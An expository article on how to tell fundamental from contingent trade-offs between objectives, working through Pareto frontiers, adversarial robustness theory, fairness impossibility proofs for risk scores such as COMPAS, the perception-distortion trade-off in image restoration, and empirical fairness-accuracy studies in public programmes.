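# Fundamental and contingent trade-offs between objectives

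## What a trade-off is and what it is relative to

A trade-off is a situation in which a gain on one objective comes with a loss on another. An objective is a quantity that people want a system to maximize or minimize, such as the accuracy of a medical test, the fuel consumption of a car or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers. Most systems serve several objectives, and engineers, economists, biologists and computer scientists often report that two of them conflict. Sometimes the task itself forces the conflict, and whoever builds the system has to choose. In other cases, the conflict comes only from the data, methods or search used so far, and a better technique improves both objectives. People can rarely tell which from a system's scores on the objectives alone.

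### Attained, method and task frontiers

Suppose developers want a program that sorts photographs into categories to be right about ordinary photographs and also about photographs that an attacker has slightly altered to cause a mistake. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and a classifier that withstands them robust. The table lists six imaginary models.

| Model | Method | Ordinary images (% right) | Altered images (% right) | Status |
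|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | current | 95 | 40 | built |
| B | current | 90 | 55 | built |
| C | current | 84 | 62 | built |
| D | current | 88 | 50 | built |
| E | current | 92 | 58 | possible, not yet built |
| F | undiscovered | 97 | 75 | possible, not yet built |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. With f₁ and f₂ for the two scores, x dominates y when f₁(x) ≥ f₁(y) and f₂(x) ≥ f₂(y), and at least one inequality is strict. B dominates D, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to use D. Replacing D with B is a Pareto improvement, a change that improves at least one objective and worsens none. Replacing A with B is not, because it gains 15 points on altered images but loses 5 on ordinary ones.

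The frontier of a set of options consists of the options that no other option in the set dominates. If the frontier contains only one outcome, there is no trade-off, because that outcome is best on every objective. If it contains two different outcomes, there is a trade-off, because neither dominates the other, so whichever is better on one objective is worse on another. Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends on the set of options considered, and people use at least three different sets.

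The attained frontier contains the best combinations that any system built so far has reached. Here it consists of A, B and C, and the two scores clearly conflict. The method frontier contains the best combinations that a given family of methods could reach with ideal tuning. Suppose that ideal tuning of the current method would produce E but could not improve on A or C. The method frontier is then A, E and C. The conflict remains but is milder, since moving from A to E loses 3 points on one score and gains 18 on the other. The task frontier contains the best combinations that any system could reach, given how the task, the measures and the resources are defined. If F is the best that any system could do on either score, the task frontier is F alone and there is no conflict. The trade-off among A, B and C is then contingent, meaning that it appears on the attained or method frontier but can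 be removed by a better method, more data or more compute.

Suppose instead that F cannot exist, and that the best systems anyone could ever build score either 97 and 65 or 93 and 75. A system at 97 and 65 would still dominate every model from A to E, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But the task frontier now contains two outcomes, and the trade-off between them is fundamental, meaning that no method can remove it while the task's definition stays the same. Developers who have only A, B, C and D would see the same scores whether or not F could exist.

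Something close to the case with F has occurred. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) discusses an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues used neural networks to distinguish points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on another with a different radius. State-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples near most points. But a very simple classifier that uses only a point's distance from the centre is both accurate and robust on this task, so the difficulty was specific to one kind of network.

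A small sample of systems can also give a false picture of the frontier's shape. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) describes this problem for biologists who infer trade-offs from mutations. Few variants of an organism lie near the frontier, so if the organism starts there, a couple of typical mutations will tend to move it away. These mutations can suggest the opposite of the real relation between the two traits. Biologists have to make many or all of the possible mutations to find the rare ones that move the organism along the frontier.

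### What one has to hold fixed

Economists have long used a frontier of this sort, the production-possibility frontier, to describe whole economies. In the textbook example, it shows the largest quantity of guns that an economy can produce for each quantity of butter if it uses its existing resources and technology fully and efficiently. An economy with idle workers lies below the frontier and can produce more of both goods. Once it reaches the frontier, it can produce more of both only if its resources grow or its technology improves, which moves the frontier outwards. This is closer to a method frontier than to a task frontier because it takes present technology as given.

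Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, extended the idea from goods to any state of affairs that people might want to bring about. His constraints range from rigid ones (logical consistency, the laws of nature, human biology) to more malleable ones, such as technology, institutions, money and what people can bring themselves to do. People can convert one resource into another, or invest some now to have more later, so more may be attainable eventually than is feasible today. But Wiens cautions that malleable constraints may also have hard limits, even if nobody can say where those limits lie, so we cannot assume that a malleable constraint will loosen.

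In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) makes a similar point about the word "can". To say that something can happen, he writes, is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which. Lewis could speak Finnish, relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, whereas an ape could not. Relative to a larger set of facts that included his lack of training, he could not speak it either. Both statements about Lewis are true, and confusion arises only when someone switches from one set of facts to the other in the middle of an argument.

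Claims about trade-offs invite this slide. "No classifier can score above 90 on both kinds of image" is an incomplete statement until one adds what stays the same, and at least five conditions matter:

- the definitions of the objectives. If the attacker may change an image without limit, he can replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier will withstand him. If he may change each pixel only slightly, a robust classifier may well exist;
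- the data distribution, i.e. which inputs occur and how often;
- the sample size, i.e. how many examples the system learns from;
- the compute available for training the system and for running it;
- the family of methods.

A trade-off is fundamental only relative to conditions that are held fixed. For example, a conflict that is unavoidable with ten thousand training images may disappear with a million. A hospital that will never have more than ten thousand can reasonably call the conflict fundamental, while a company that can buy the other 990,000 can reasonably call it contingent, even if they agree on all the facts. A claim that a trade-off is fundamental therefore can't be checked unless it specifies which conditions are fixed.

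Some of the conditions are easy to overlook. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained language models of about 7 billion parameters towards pairs of objectives, always including helpfulness, and varied the weight on each. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight (in their main condition), as did coherence and helpfulness, while concision and helpfulness traded off. For honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, GPT-4 rather than human annotators had scored the training data, and every model did worse than its starting point on the objective paired with helpfulness, whatever the weight. These models had also started to write very long and repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a control on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. That is a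 large gain, given that training had raised correctness, in the successful case, from 0.636 to at most about 0.71. They conclude that length and repetition strongly confounded the apparent conflict. Whether the objectives are compatible remains open, because the same scoring model judged both sets of answers, and Tsoi and Dönmez say that settling the question would take an independent evaluator.

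The frontier may even depend on the people choosing a point on it. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) criticises models of organisational trade-offs for assuming that the frontier is stable and set from outside the organisation. It argues that internal conflicts cancel out some of an organisation's efforts and so distort the frontier, which would help explain why managers who keep reordering their priorities often fail to resolve the tension between objectives.

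### Sources of conflict, from hardest to softest

Bubeck and colleagues gave four mutually exclusive reasons why no available classifier might be robust, and these carry over to other pairs of objectives that no available system does well on together. The reasons are easiest to understand by supposing that the developer has unlimited data, then unlimited compute as well, and so on, and checking at each step whether the conflict remains.

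A logical conflict survives every concession, because no system with both properties exists. Fawzi and colleagues, for example, studied images that a smooth function generates from random Gaussian noise, and showed that no classifier whatever can withstand changes to that noise above a certain modest size. (Humans seem to classify real images robustly, with few errors, so the result may not describe real images well.)

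In a statistical conflict, a good system exists, but there is too little data to find it, even with unlimited compute. Schmidt and colleagues described a case with two well-separated clouds of points. One training example is enough to learn to tell the clouds apart, but the number needed to do so robustly grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions.

A computational conflict remains when there is enough data but no algorithm can do the work in a feasible time. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is easy to learn without robustness and can be learned robustly from a moderate number of examples. But any algorithm that relies on statistical averages over the data, as most known learning algorithms do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to learn it robustly. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and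 Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) uses a list of five "worlds" to distinguish tasks whose robust classifiers are too slow to run from tasks where a robust classifier runs quickly but is infeasible to find. The paper proves that both kinds of task exist, though the proof for the second kind relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The last possibility is a methodological conflict, in which a good system exists and people could find and run it with the resources they have, but nobody has yet worked out the right method. Researchers who defend classifiers against attack work in the hope that this is their situation. In 2018, the best defence known to Bubeck and colleagues classified fewer than half of the altered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary classifiers got more than 95% of the unaltered ones right. Any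 of the four explanations could account for a gap of that size.

Degwekar and colleagues argue for the softest one. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, the task yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography rests on such functions, and they would be surprised if classifying everyday images yielded one. So they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that where an efficient robust classifier exists for a natural task, people can also find it efficiently but haven't yet worked out how. This suggestion depends on a judgement about which tasks are natural, and the theorem uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn" that excludes some kinds of difficulty.

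### Moving along a frontier, catching up and shifting it

A developer who reports a better system may have done one of three things. Replacing A with B is a movement along the frontier. One score rises and the other falls, and only the developer's choice has changed. Replacing D with B is catch-up, a movement towards a frontier others have already reached. Both scores rise, so it is a Pareto improvement for the team that had been using D, but we learn nothing new about what is possible because B already existed. Building E or F would be a frontier shift, which moves the attained frontier and makes available combinations of scores that nobody had reached.

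Catch-up and frontier shift are easy to confuse, since a paper that compares a new system with a weak baseline will report gains on both objectives in either case. Economists measure the two separately for countries. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) attributed all US productivity growth between 1979 and 1988 to frontier shift (technical change), but almost half of Japan's to catch-up (gains in efficiency).

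### Why one success outweighs many failures

A combination of scores is impossible if no system that anyone could build under the stated conditions would achieve it. One working system refutes a claim of impossibility, but no number of failures can establish it, because they cover only the systems that people have tried. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of someone who fails to see a unicorn in one place, which does not show that there are none elsewhere. As Lewis wrote, "We often try and fail to do what we are able to do." Establishing impossibility requires a proof, and a proof establishes it only for cases that satisfy its premises.

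A working system refutes a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions, so a model that learned from a hundred times as many images doesn't refute a claim about small samples. It also refutes only the claim about the particular combination of scores it achieves. In the version of the example without F, a system scoring 97 and 65 would show that A, B and C are not the best possible, but developers would still have to choose between it and a system scoring 93 and 75.

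People who study reported trade-offs tend to hold one of three views. The first is that some trade-offs follow from the task itself. For example, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy different fairness criteria at once. The second is that most reported trade-offs come from methods and data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), for example, attributes the apparent inevitability of the conflict between fairness and accuracy to the habit of evaluating single algorithms instead of the whole product around them. The third is that frontiers move, often a long way, but some person or organisation still has to make a choice wherever they stop.

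## The view that some trade-offs follow from the task

People who think that some trade-offs follow from the task itself can point to impossibility proofs. Such a proof shows that no system can meet all of a given set of requirements while certain premises about the world hold. Most of these proofs leave exceptions, special cases in which the requirements are compatible. Two examples are short enough to work through here, one about risk scores that are supposed to be fair to different groups of people and one about software that restores damaged images.

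### Fair labels for groups with different base rates

Some American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did, it had labelled black defendants low-risk about half as often. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the data supported both claims, and proved that a tool with the property Northpointe defended must have unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffend at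 different rates.

Her argument uses four quantities, which one calculates separately for each group:

- the prevalence or base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.

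Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and Np(1 − FNR) of these correctly get a high-risk label. These true positives make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

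FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalences, their false positive rates generally have to differ. This follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds whether software, a judge or a coin toss assigned the labels. For example, if both groups have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, but 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 reoffend, the false positive rate is 0.3 in group 1 and about 0.13 in group 2.

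| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in group 1 as in group 2. The developer can equalize these rates only by creating another inequality. Lowering group 1's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping the PPV at 0.7 would mean missing 70% of group 1's reoffenders instead of 30%. Raising group 2's rate to 30% is impossible at that PPV, because the rate would reach only 18.4% even if the tool caught every reoffender in group 2. The developer could instead set both error rates to 30% in both groups. Group 2 would then have 210 true positives and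 210 false positives, so people labeled high-risk would have a 50% chance of reoffending in group 2, compared with 70% in group 1.

Moving the cutoff between low and high risk does not close the gap in error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of 20,000 people with the same two base rates, in which the gap persisted across the whole range of cutoffs. Which inequality is the least bad depends on the use. The book suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, since a false positive there is a person held who would not have offended.

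In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPV and equal FNR, the identity would imply a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which widens the gap. Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff of 4 on the ten-point scale was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 too.

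### Fair scores, and the two exceptions

Many tools give a probability instead of a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these scores. They set three requirements:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% reoffend;
- balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups;
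- balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

If a tool is calibrated within a group, the scores in that group add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the group's average score is p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance requirements make x and y the same in both groups, so they have to satisfy this equation for both values of p. With prevalences of 0.5 and 0.3, x has to equal both 1 − y and three-sevenths of 1 − y. That is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

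The proof therefore leaves two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal prevalence. When prevalence is equal, both groups have the same equation, and many pairs satisfy it. A tool can then meet all three requirements by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score, though it couldn't tell people apart. Chouldechova's version for labels widens the first exception slightly. If the PPV is 1, the false positive rate is 0 at any prevalence, so a tool that never wrongly labels anyone high-risk can treat both groups equally even if it misses some reoffenders. Her requirements are weaker here because they don't cover what a low-risk label means.

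The requirements so far are for exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who build these tools can often accept small differences.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed how the conflict shrinks as a tool approaches one of the exceptions. If scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the two kinds of imbalance equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the reoffenders and its share of the non-reoffenders. In the example above, 70% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk reoffend across the two groups combined, so we can replace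 the labels with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The mean squared error is then 0.18, and group 1 makes up 62.5% of reoffenders and 41.7% of non-reoffenders, so the total is 0.18 × 0.208, or about 0.0375. The total falls to zero if the predictions are perfect or the prevalences are equal, which matches the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Better engineering helps with this conflict because a more accurate tool has less unfairness to distribute, but accuracy would have to be perfect to remove the conflict completely. When Elzayn and Goldin tried existing fairness software on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew because accuracy fell. The total needs careful interpretation, since unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in it.

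A different choice of requirements can change the exceptions. Demographic parity requires a tool to give high-risk labels to the same share of each group. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their prevalences, a bound discussed in *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025). This is because, if the tool labels a share q of each group high-risk, at least |q − 0.5| of group 1 and |q − 0.3| of group 2 must have the wrong label, and these always add up to at least 0.2. Perfect prediction is no longer an exception, because a perfect tool would label 50% of one group and 30% of the other high-risk, which violates demographic parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work from fixed combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also proves that, when base rates differ, removing all information about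 group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything useful for prediction too.

### Accurate and realistic images

Restoration software tries to recover a photograph from a noisy, blurred or low-resolution copy. Its developers want low distortion, the average difference between the restored image and the original. They also want high perceptual quality, meaning that restored images look like real photographs, whether or not they match the originals. Programs with the most realistic output often had worse distortion, and researchers commonly blamed the distortion measures and looked for better ones. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the two objectives conflict in general, so a better distortion measure would not remove the problem.

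To define perceptual quality, they imagine an observer who sees one image and decides whether it is real or restored. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + d/2, where d measures how far the distribution of restored images is from that of real ones (the total variation distance). If the distributions are identical, d is 0 and the observer can do no better than guess at random. Perfect perceptual quality therefore means that restored images have the same distribution as real ones.

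The conflict appears even when the task is to guess a single number. Suppose a hidden value is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the observation contains no information about it. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which is always off by 1 and so has a squared error of 1. But a real value is never 0, so the observer can always tell that the guess is fake. A program that instead picks +1 or −1 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, but the observer can't distinguish its guesses from real values. Always guessing +1 also has an average squared error of 2. Each guess looks plausible on its own, but the observer could still tell guesses from real values more reliably than by tossing a coin, because real values are −1 half the time.

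Similarly, the image restoration with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that could have produced the observation, weighted by their probability, and an average of several sharp images is usually blurred. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a collection of pictures of handwritten digits, and the program with the lowest squared error returned blurry digits unlike any in the collection. They also tried a measure that counts only whether a guess is exactly right. The best strategy under that measure is to choose the most probable image, which avoids averaging. The collection included many copies of a blank image, and as the noise increased, more and more of the restored images were blank.

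They then proved a result for distortion measures in general, which applies when the observation leaves real doubt about the original. If exactly one program minimises distortion, its output may happen to have the right distribution, but an arbitrarily small change to the statistics of the problem can make it wrong. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong distribution. Low distortion and the right distribution can still coincide in particular cases. For example, suppose the hidden +1 or −1 is observed through certain kinds of symmetric noise, and only exact matches count. Reporting the sign of the observation is then right as often as possible, and it also produces +1 and −1 equally often. But a developer cannot rely on one measure to behave this way across different noise levels and tasks.

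### The shape of the curve and its largest cost

Blau and Michaeli define a curve that gives the best perceptual quality attainable at each level of distortion, which is the task frontier for these two objectives. They measure perceptual quality as a distance from real images, so lower is better on both axes. They prove that the curve never rises as the permitted distortion increases. This part follows almost immediately, because any program that meets a stricter limit on distortion also meets a looser one.

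The curve is also provably convex, under a mild condition on how one measures the distance between distributions. If a developer has two programs and tosses a coin to decide which to use on each image, the average distortion is halfway between theirs, and the distance from real images is at most halfway between theirs. So the curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The trade-off is therefore harshest at the ends. When distortion is already close to its minimum, reducing it slightly further sacrifices a lot of realism, and when the images are already very realistic, making them slightly more so adds a lot of distortion.

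For squared error, they also found that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest possible error. A program can reach perfect realism by drawing at random from the images that could have produced the observation, in proportion to their probability. The original and the random draw then vary around the same average, independently and by the same amount, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the minimum. In the example with +1 and −1, the error increases from 1 to 2.

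Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, later found the exact curve for squared error. They measure realism with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far, in root-mean-square terms, one has to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. If D\* is the lowest possible error, and P\* is the distance from real images at that error, then the lowest error at any smaller distance P is

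D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)²

In the example with a hidden +1 or −1, D\* and P\* are both 1. A program that tosses a coin and guesses +½ or −½ moves half the distance towards realism. Its error is 1.25, so it adds only a quarter of the extra error that perfect realism requires. Freirich and colleagues proved that a developer can reach every point on the curve by averaging the outputs of two programs, one with the lowest error and one with the lowest error among perfectly realistic programs. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) takes the curve as given and presents a restoration method designed to move along it.

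The full doubling is uncommon. It occurs, for example, when the observation reveals part of the signal exactly and gives no information about the rest. The hidden +1 or −1 is an extreme case in which the whole signal is unknown. Freirich and colleagues think that most practical problems are different, so developers can often do better than random draws without giving up any realism.

How much error realism adds also depends on how one defines realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reviews the corresponding results for data compression, where a decoder rebuilds a signal from a limited number of bits. For a signal of independent Gaussian (bell-curve) values compressed to one bit per value, the lowest possible squared error is 25% of the signal's variance. If each rebuilt value, considered separately, must have a realistic distribution, the paper's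 formulas give a minimum of 26.8%. If the whole sequence must look real, the minimum is 50%, assuming the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. If they share an unlimited supply, the minimum for a realistic sequence is also 26.8%. The theorem holds in all these cases, but the increase in the minimum error ranges from about 7% to 100%.

### What a proof adds to experiments

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge images to four times their size. They plotted distortion against perceptual quality for six distortion measures, and in every plot, no program did very well on both. This comparison is limited to those 16 programs, but the proof applies to every rule for turning an observation into an image, including random rules and types of neural network not yet invented.

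The fairness theorem is just as broad. Kleinberg and colleagues allow any way of sorting people by their recorded features and giving them scores, and they note that the result applies equally to human decision-makers. They also assume that the procedure already knows what share of people with each combination of features will reoffend, which a real developer would have to estimate from data. More data or a faster computer would not remove the conflict, because the proof already assumes these shares are known and sets no limit on computation. The conflict is therefore logical in the sense that Bubeck and colleagues used for robust classifiers. Theorems with the same general form limit how fast a noisy channel can carry messages and, under certain assumptions, how accurate a robust classifier can be.

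Existing systems may still fall short of the frontier. In the test with handwritten digits, Blau and Michaeli trained a neural network that had the same distortion as the program that picks the most probable image, but much better perceptual quality. This improvement is consistent with their theorem.

A proof also shows which changes might avoid the trade-off. Adjusting scores cannot satisfy all three fairness requirements, but better information about each person brings a tool closer to perfect prediction, and a cleaner photograph leaves restoration software less detail to reconstruct. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, try to use the exception for equal prevalence. Earlier proofs treat each group's behaviour as fixed, whereas Penn and Patty let people respond to the consequences of a label, such as the size of a fine. In their design,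 the institution first equalises the error rates by randomly changing some decisions, then adjusts the consequences for each group until both comply at the same rate. The error rates and the meaning of a label are then the same for both groups. But the same decision may now carry a heavier penalty for one group, which Penn and Patty present as a new trade-off rather than a refutation of the old theorem.

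A proof's list of exceptions is complete only if its premises hold, and some premises are easy to miss. The fairness theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome, such as reoffending. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only information available to a tool is whether a person's outcome is above or below one half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are imperfect and the groups have different average outcomes, so neither exception applies. Yet people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility returns if a group's share of the people with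 a given outcome either never falls or never rises as the outcome increases, and the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. The counterexample doesn't meet the second condition, because its prediction jumps by 0.5 as the outcome crosses one half.

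## The view that most reported trade-offs come from methods and data

Most reported trade-offs are not supported by an impossibility proof. Typically, researchers build several systems, notice that the ones that do better on one objective do worse on another, and report a conflict. People who hold the second view think these conflicts usually come from the methods and data used. They have developed this argument most fully for fairness and accuracy in machine learning.

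### How a pattern became an assumption

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) traces how researchers came to regard the conflict between fairness and accuracy as inherent. Researchers run or cite experiments in which fairer models are less accurate, and decide that a mathematical trade-off is a good way to model the problem. Few derive the trade-off from theory. The field then tends to accept it as a fact, whichever measures of fairness and accuracy are in use. But a researcher who assumes that accuracy must fall as fairness rises can only ask how much of each to choose, and won't discover that the two sometimes support each other.

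The curve makes sense for some problems. Cooper and Abrams give the example of a company with a fixed amount of steel that must build fewer cars to build more planes. They doubt that the same reasoning applies to problems like fair hiring, where there is no obvious equivalent of the steel. They also point out that papers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but rarely the cost of accuracy, so fairness is usually the objective that needs justifying.

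Cooper and Abrams's most serious criticism concerns how researchers measure accuracy, which is usually the share of past labels that a model reproduces. Suppose that past discrimination led a bank to wrongly mark 50 black applicants as likely defaulters in its records of 1,000 loan applicants. A model that is right about everyone matches 95% of the records, while a model that repeats the discrimination matches all of them. Correcting the injustice therefore lowers measured accuracy even though the corrected model makes fewer mistakes. Cooper and Abrams show that measured accuracy can mislead, but they don't estimate how much of the published conflict comes from bad labels.

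### One classifier and two sets of scores

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that the same classifier can appear to sacrifice accuracy on one set of data and be the most accurate possible on another. In their example, an exam is meant to identify qualified applicants in two groups, and half of each group is qualified. In the advantaged group, unqualified applicants score 0 on average and qualified applicants score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4 with the same standard deviation, so the exam separates the two kinds of applicant less well.

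The most accurate cutoff for the advantaged group is 2, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified applicants. For the disadvantaged group it is 2.5, halfway between the group's two averages (the paper prints 1.5, which doesn't fit its own formula), and this rejects 6.7% of the group's qualified applicants. The fairness requirement is equal opportunity, which means qualified applicants have the same chance of rejection in both groups. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 achieves this, but more unqualified applicants then pass.

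| Cutoff for the disadvantaged group | Scores used | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | observed | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | observed | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | ideal | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

On the observed scores, fairness raises the group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. The last row assumes an ideal world in which the exam works equally well for both groups, so unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also average 0. The cutoff of 2 is then both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues proved that whenever the data separate one group less well than the other, there is an ideal distribution on which a fair classifier is also the most accurate one. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

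One objection is that someone has to choose the ideal distribution. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not unique and suggest choosing one as close as possible to the observed data, but this is a choice too. Somebody else might think that disadvantage had lowered only the qualified applicants' scores, and that in a fair world they would have averaged 5 while the unqualified applicants still averaged 1. The exam would again work equally well for both groups, but the best cutoff would now be 3. With the actual scores, a cutoff of 3 would reject 16% of the qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group. So the cutoff should fall from 2.5 under the first idea of a fair world and rise under the second, and we cannot tell from the observed scores which idea is right. Dutta and colleagues exclude the second by also requiring the classifier to be fair on the observed data, which is a further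 judgement about what fairness means.

Their theorem also assumes that the labels are correct and that only the exam scores are distorted. Cooper and Abrams object that this ignores biased labels. If the labels are correct, the 9.1% in the table is a real error rate, and a school that lowers its cutoff to 2 will admit more unqualified people, whatever the scores would have been in a fairer world.

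Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, are more explicit about the choice. In their fair world, attributes such as race or gender have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. All groups then have the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorem for risk scores. They say that defining such a world requires normative stipulations about which people count as equal, and that equal base rates are justified if we presume that real-world differences come entirely from discrimination and biased data collection. Someone who thinks some of the causal effects are legitimate would define a different fair world.

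### Collecting better information

Dutta and colleagues also show, without assuming an ideal world, that more data can reduce the trade-off. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes another test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. With both tests, the lowest possible error for the group falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and the error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Equal opportunity therefore adds 1.6 percentage points of error instead of 2.4. If the second test were informative enough to make the two groups equally easy to sort, equal opportunity would add no error.

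Dutta and colleagues proved that an additional feature helps in this way only if it contains information about who is qualified that the existing features lack. Records of more applicants would not help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited records. The conflict is fundamental for a school that has only the first exam, but becomes contingent if the school can give applicants another.

Cooper and Abrams object to this remedy because it can mean collecting more data about people whom governments and companies already watch closely. In effect, they add a third objective, freedom from surveillance, which the remedy may reduce. Dutta and colleagues reply that job and loan applicants often want the chance to provide more information, and that an institution can collect it from every group.

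### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much accuracy real programmes would have to give up for fairness. They studied four settings in which a model ranks people, buildings or projects by risk and the organisation can help only those at the top of the list. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for teachers.

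| Programme | Risk that the model predicts | Size of the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | return to jail within a year | 500 people | white and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | serious safety violation | too few inspections for all 4,500 properties each year | higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Help for students, El Salvador | dropping out of school | 10,000 students | students much older than their classmates, and others |
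| Classroom crowdfunding, US | project goes unfunded | 1,000 projects | poorer schools and others |

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of people on the list who had the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of people with the outcome who were on the list. For example, if the list includes 30% of the white people who will return to jail and 20% of the non-white people who will, recall is 50% higher for white people. In the unadjusted models, disparities ranged from about 50% in Johnson County to as much as 250% in El Salvador.

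To remove the disparity, Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cutoff, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length. They set the cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, because cutoffs that equalise recall among past cases might not do so among new ones. Fairness improved substantially in all four settings, and precision never differed by more than 1 percentage point, which is five people on a list of 500. The differences in precision were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but significance tests can miss real differences, so the small size of the changes is better evidence than the p-values.

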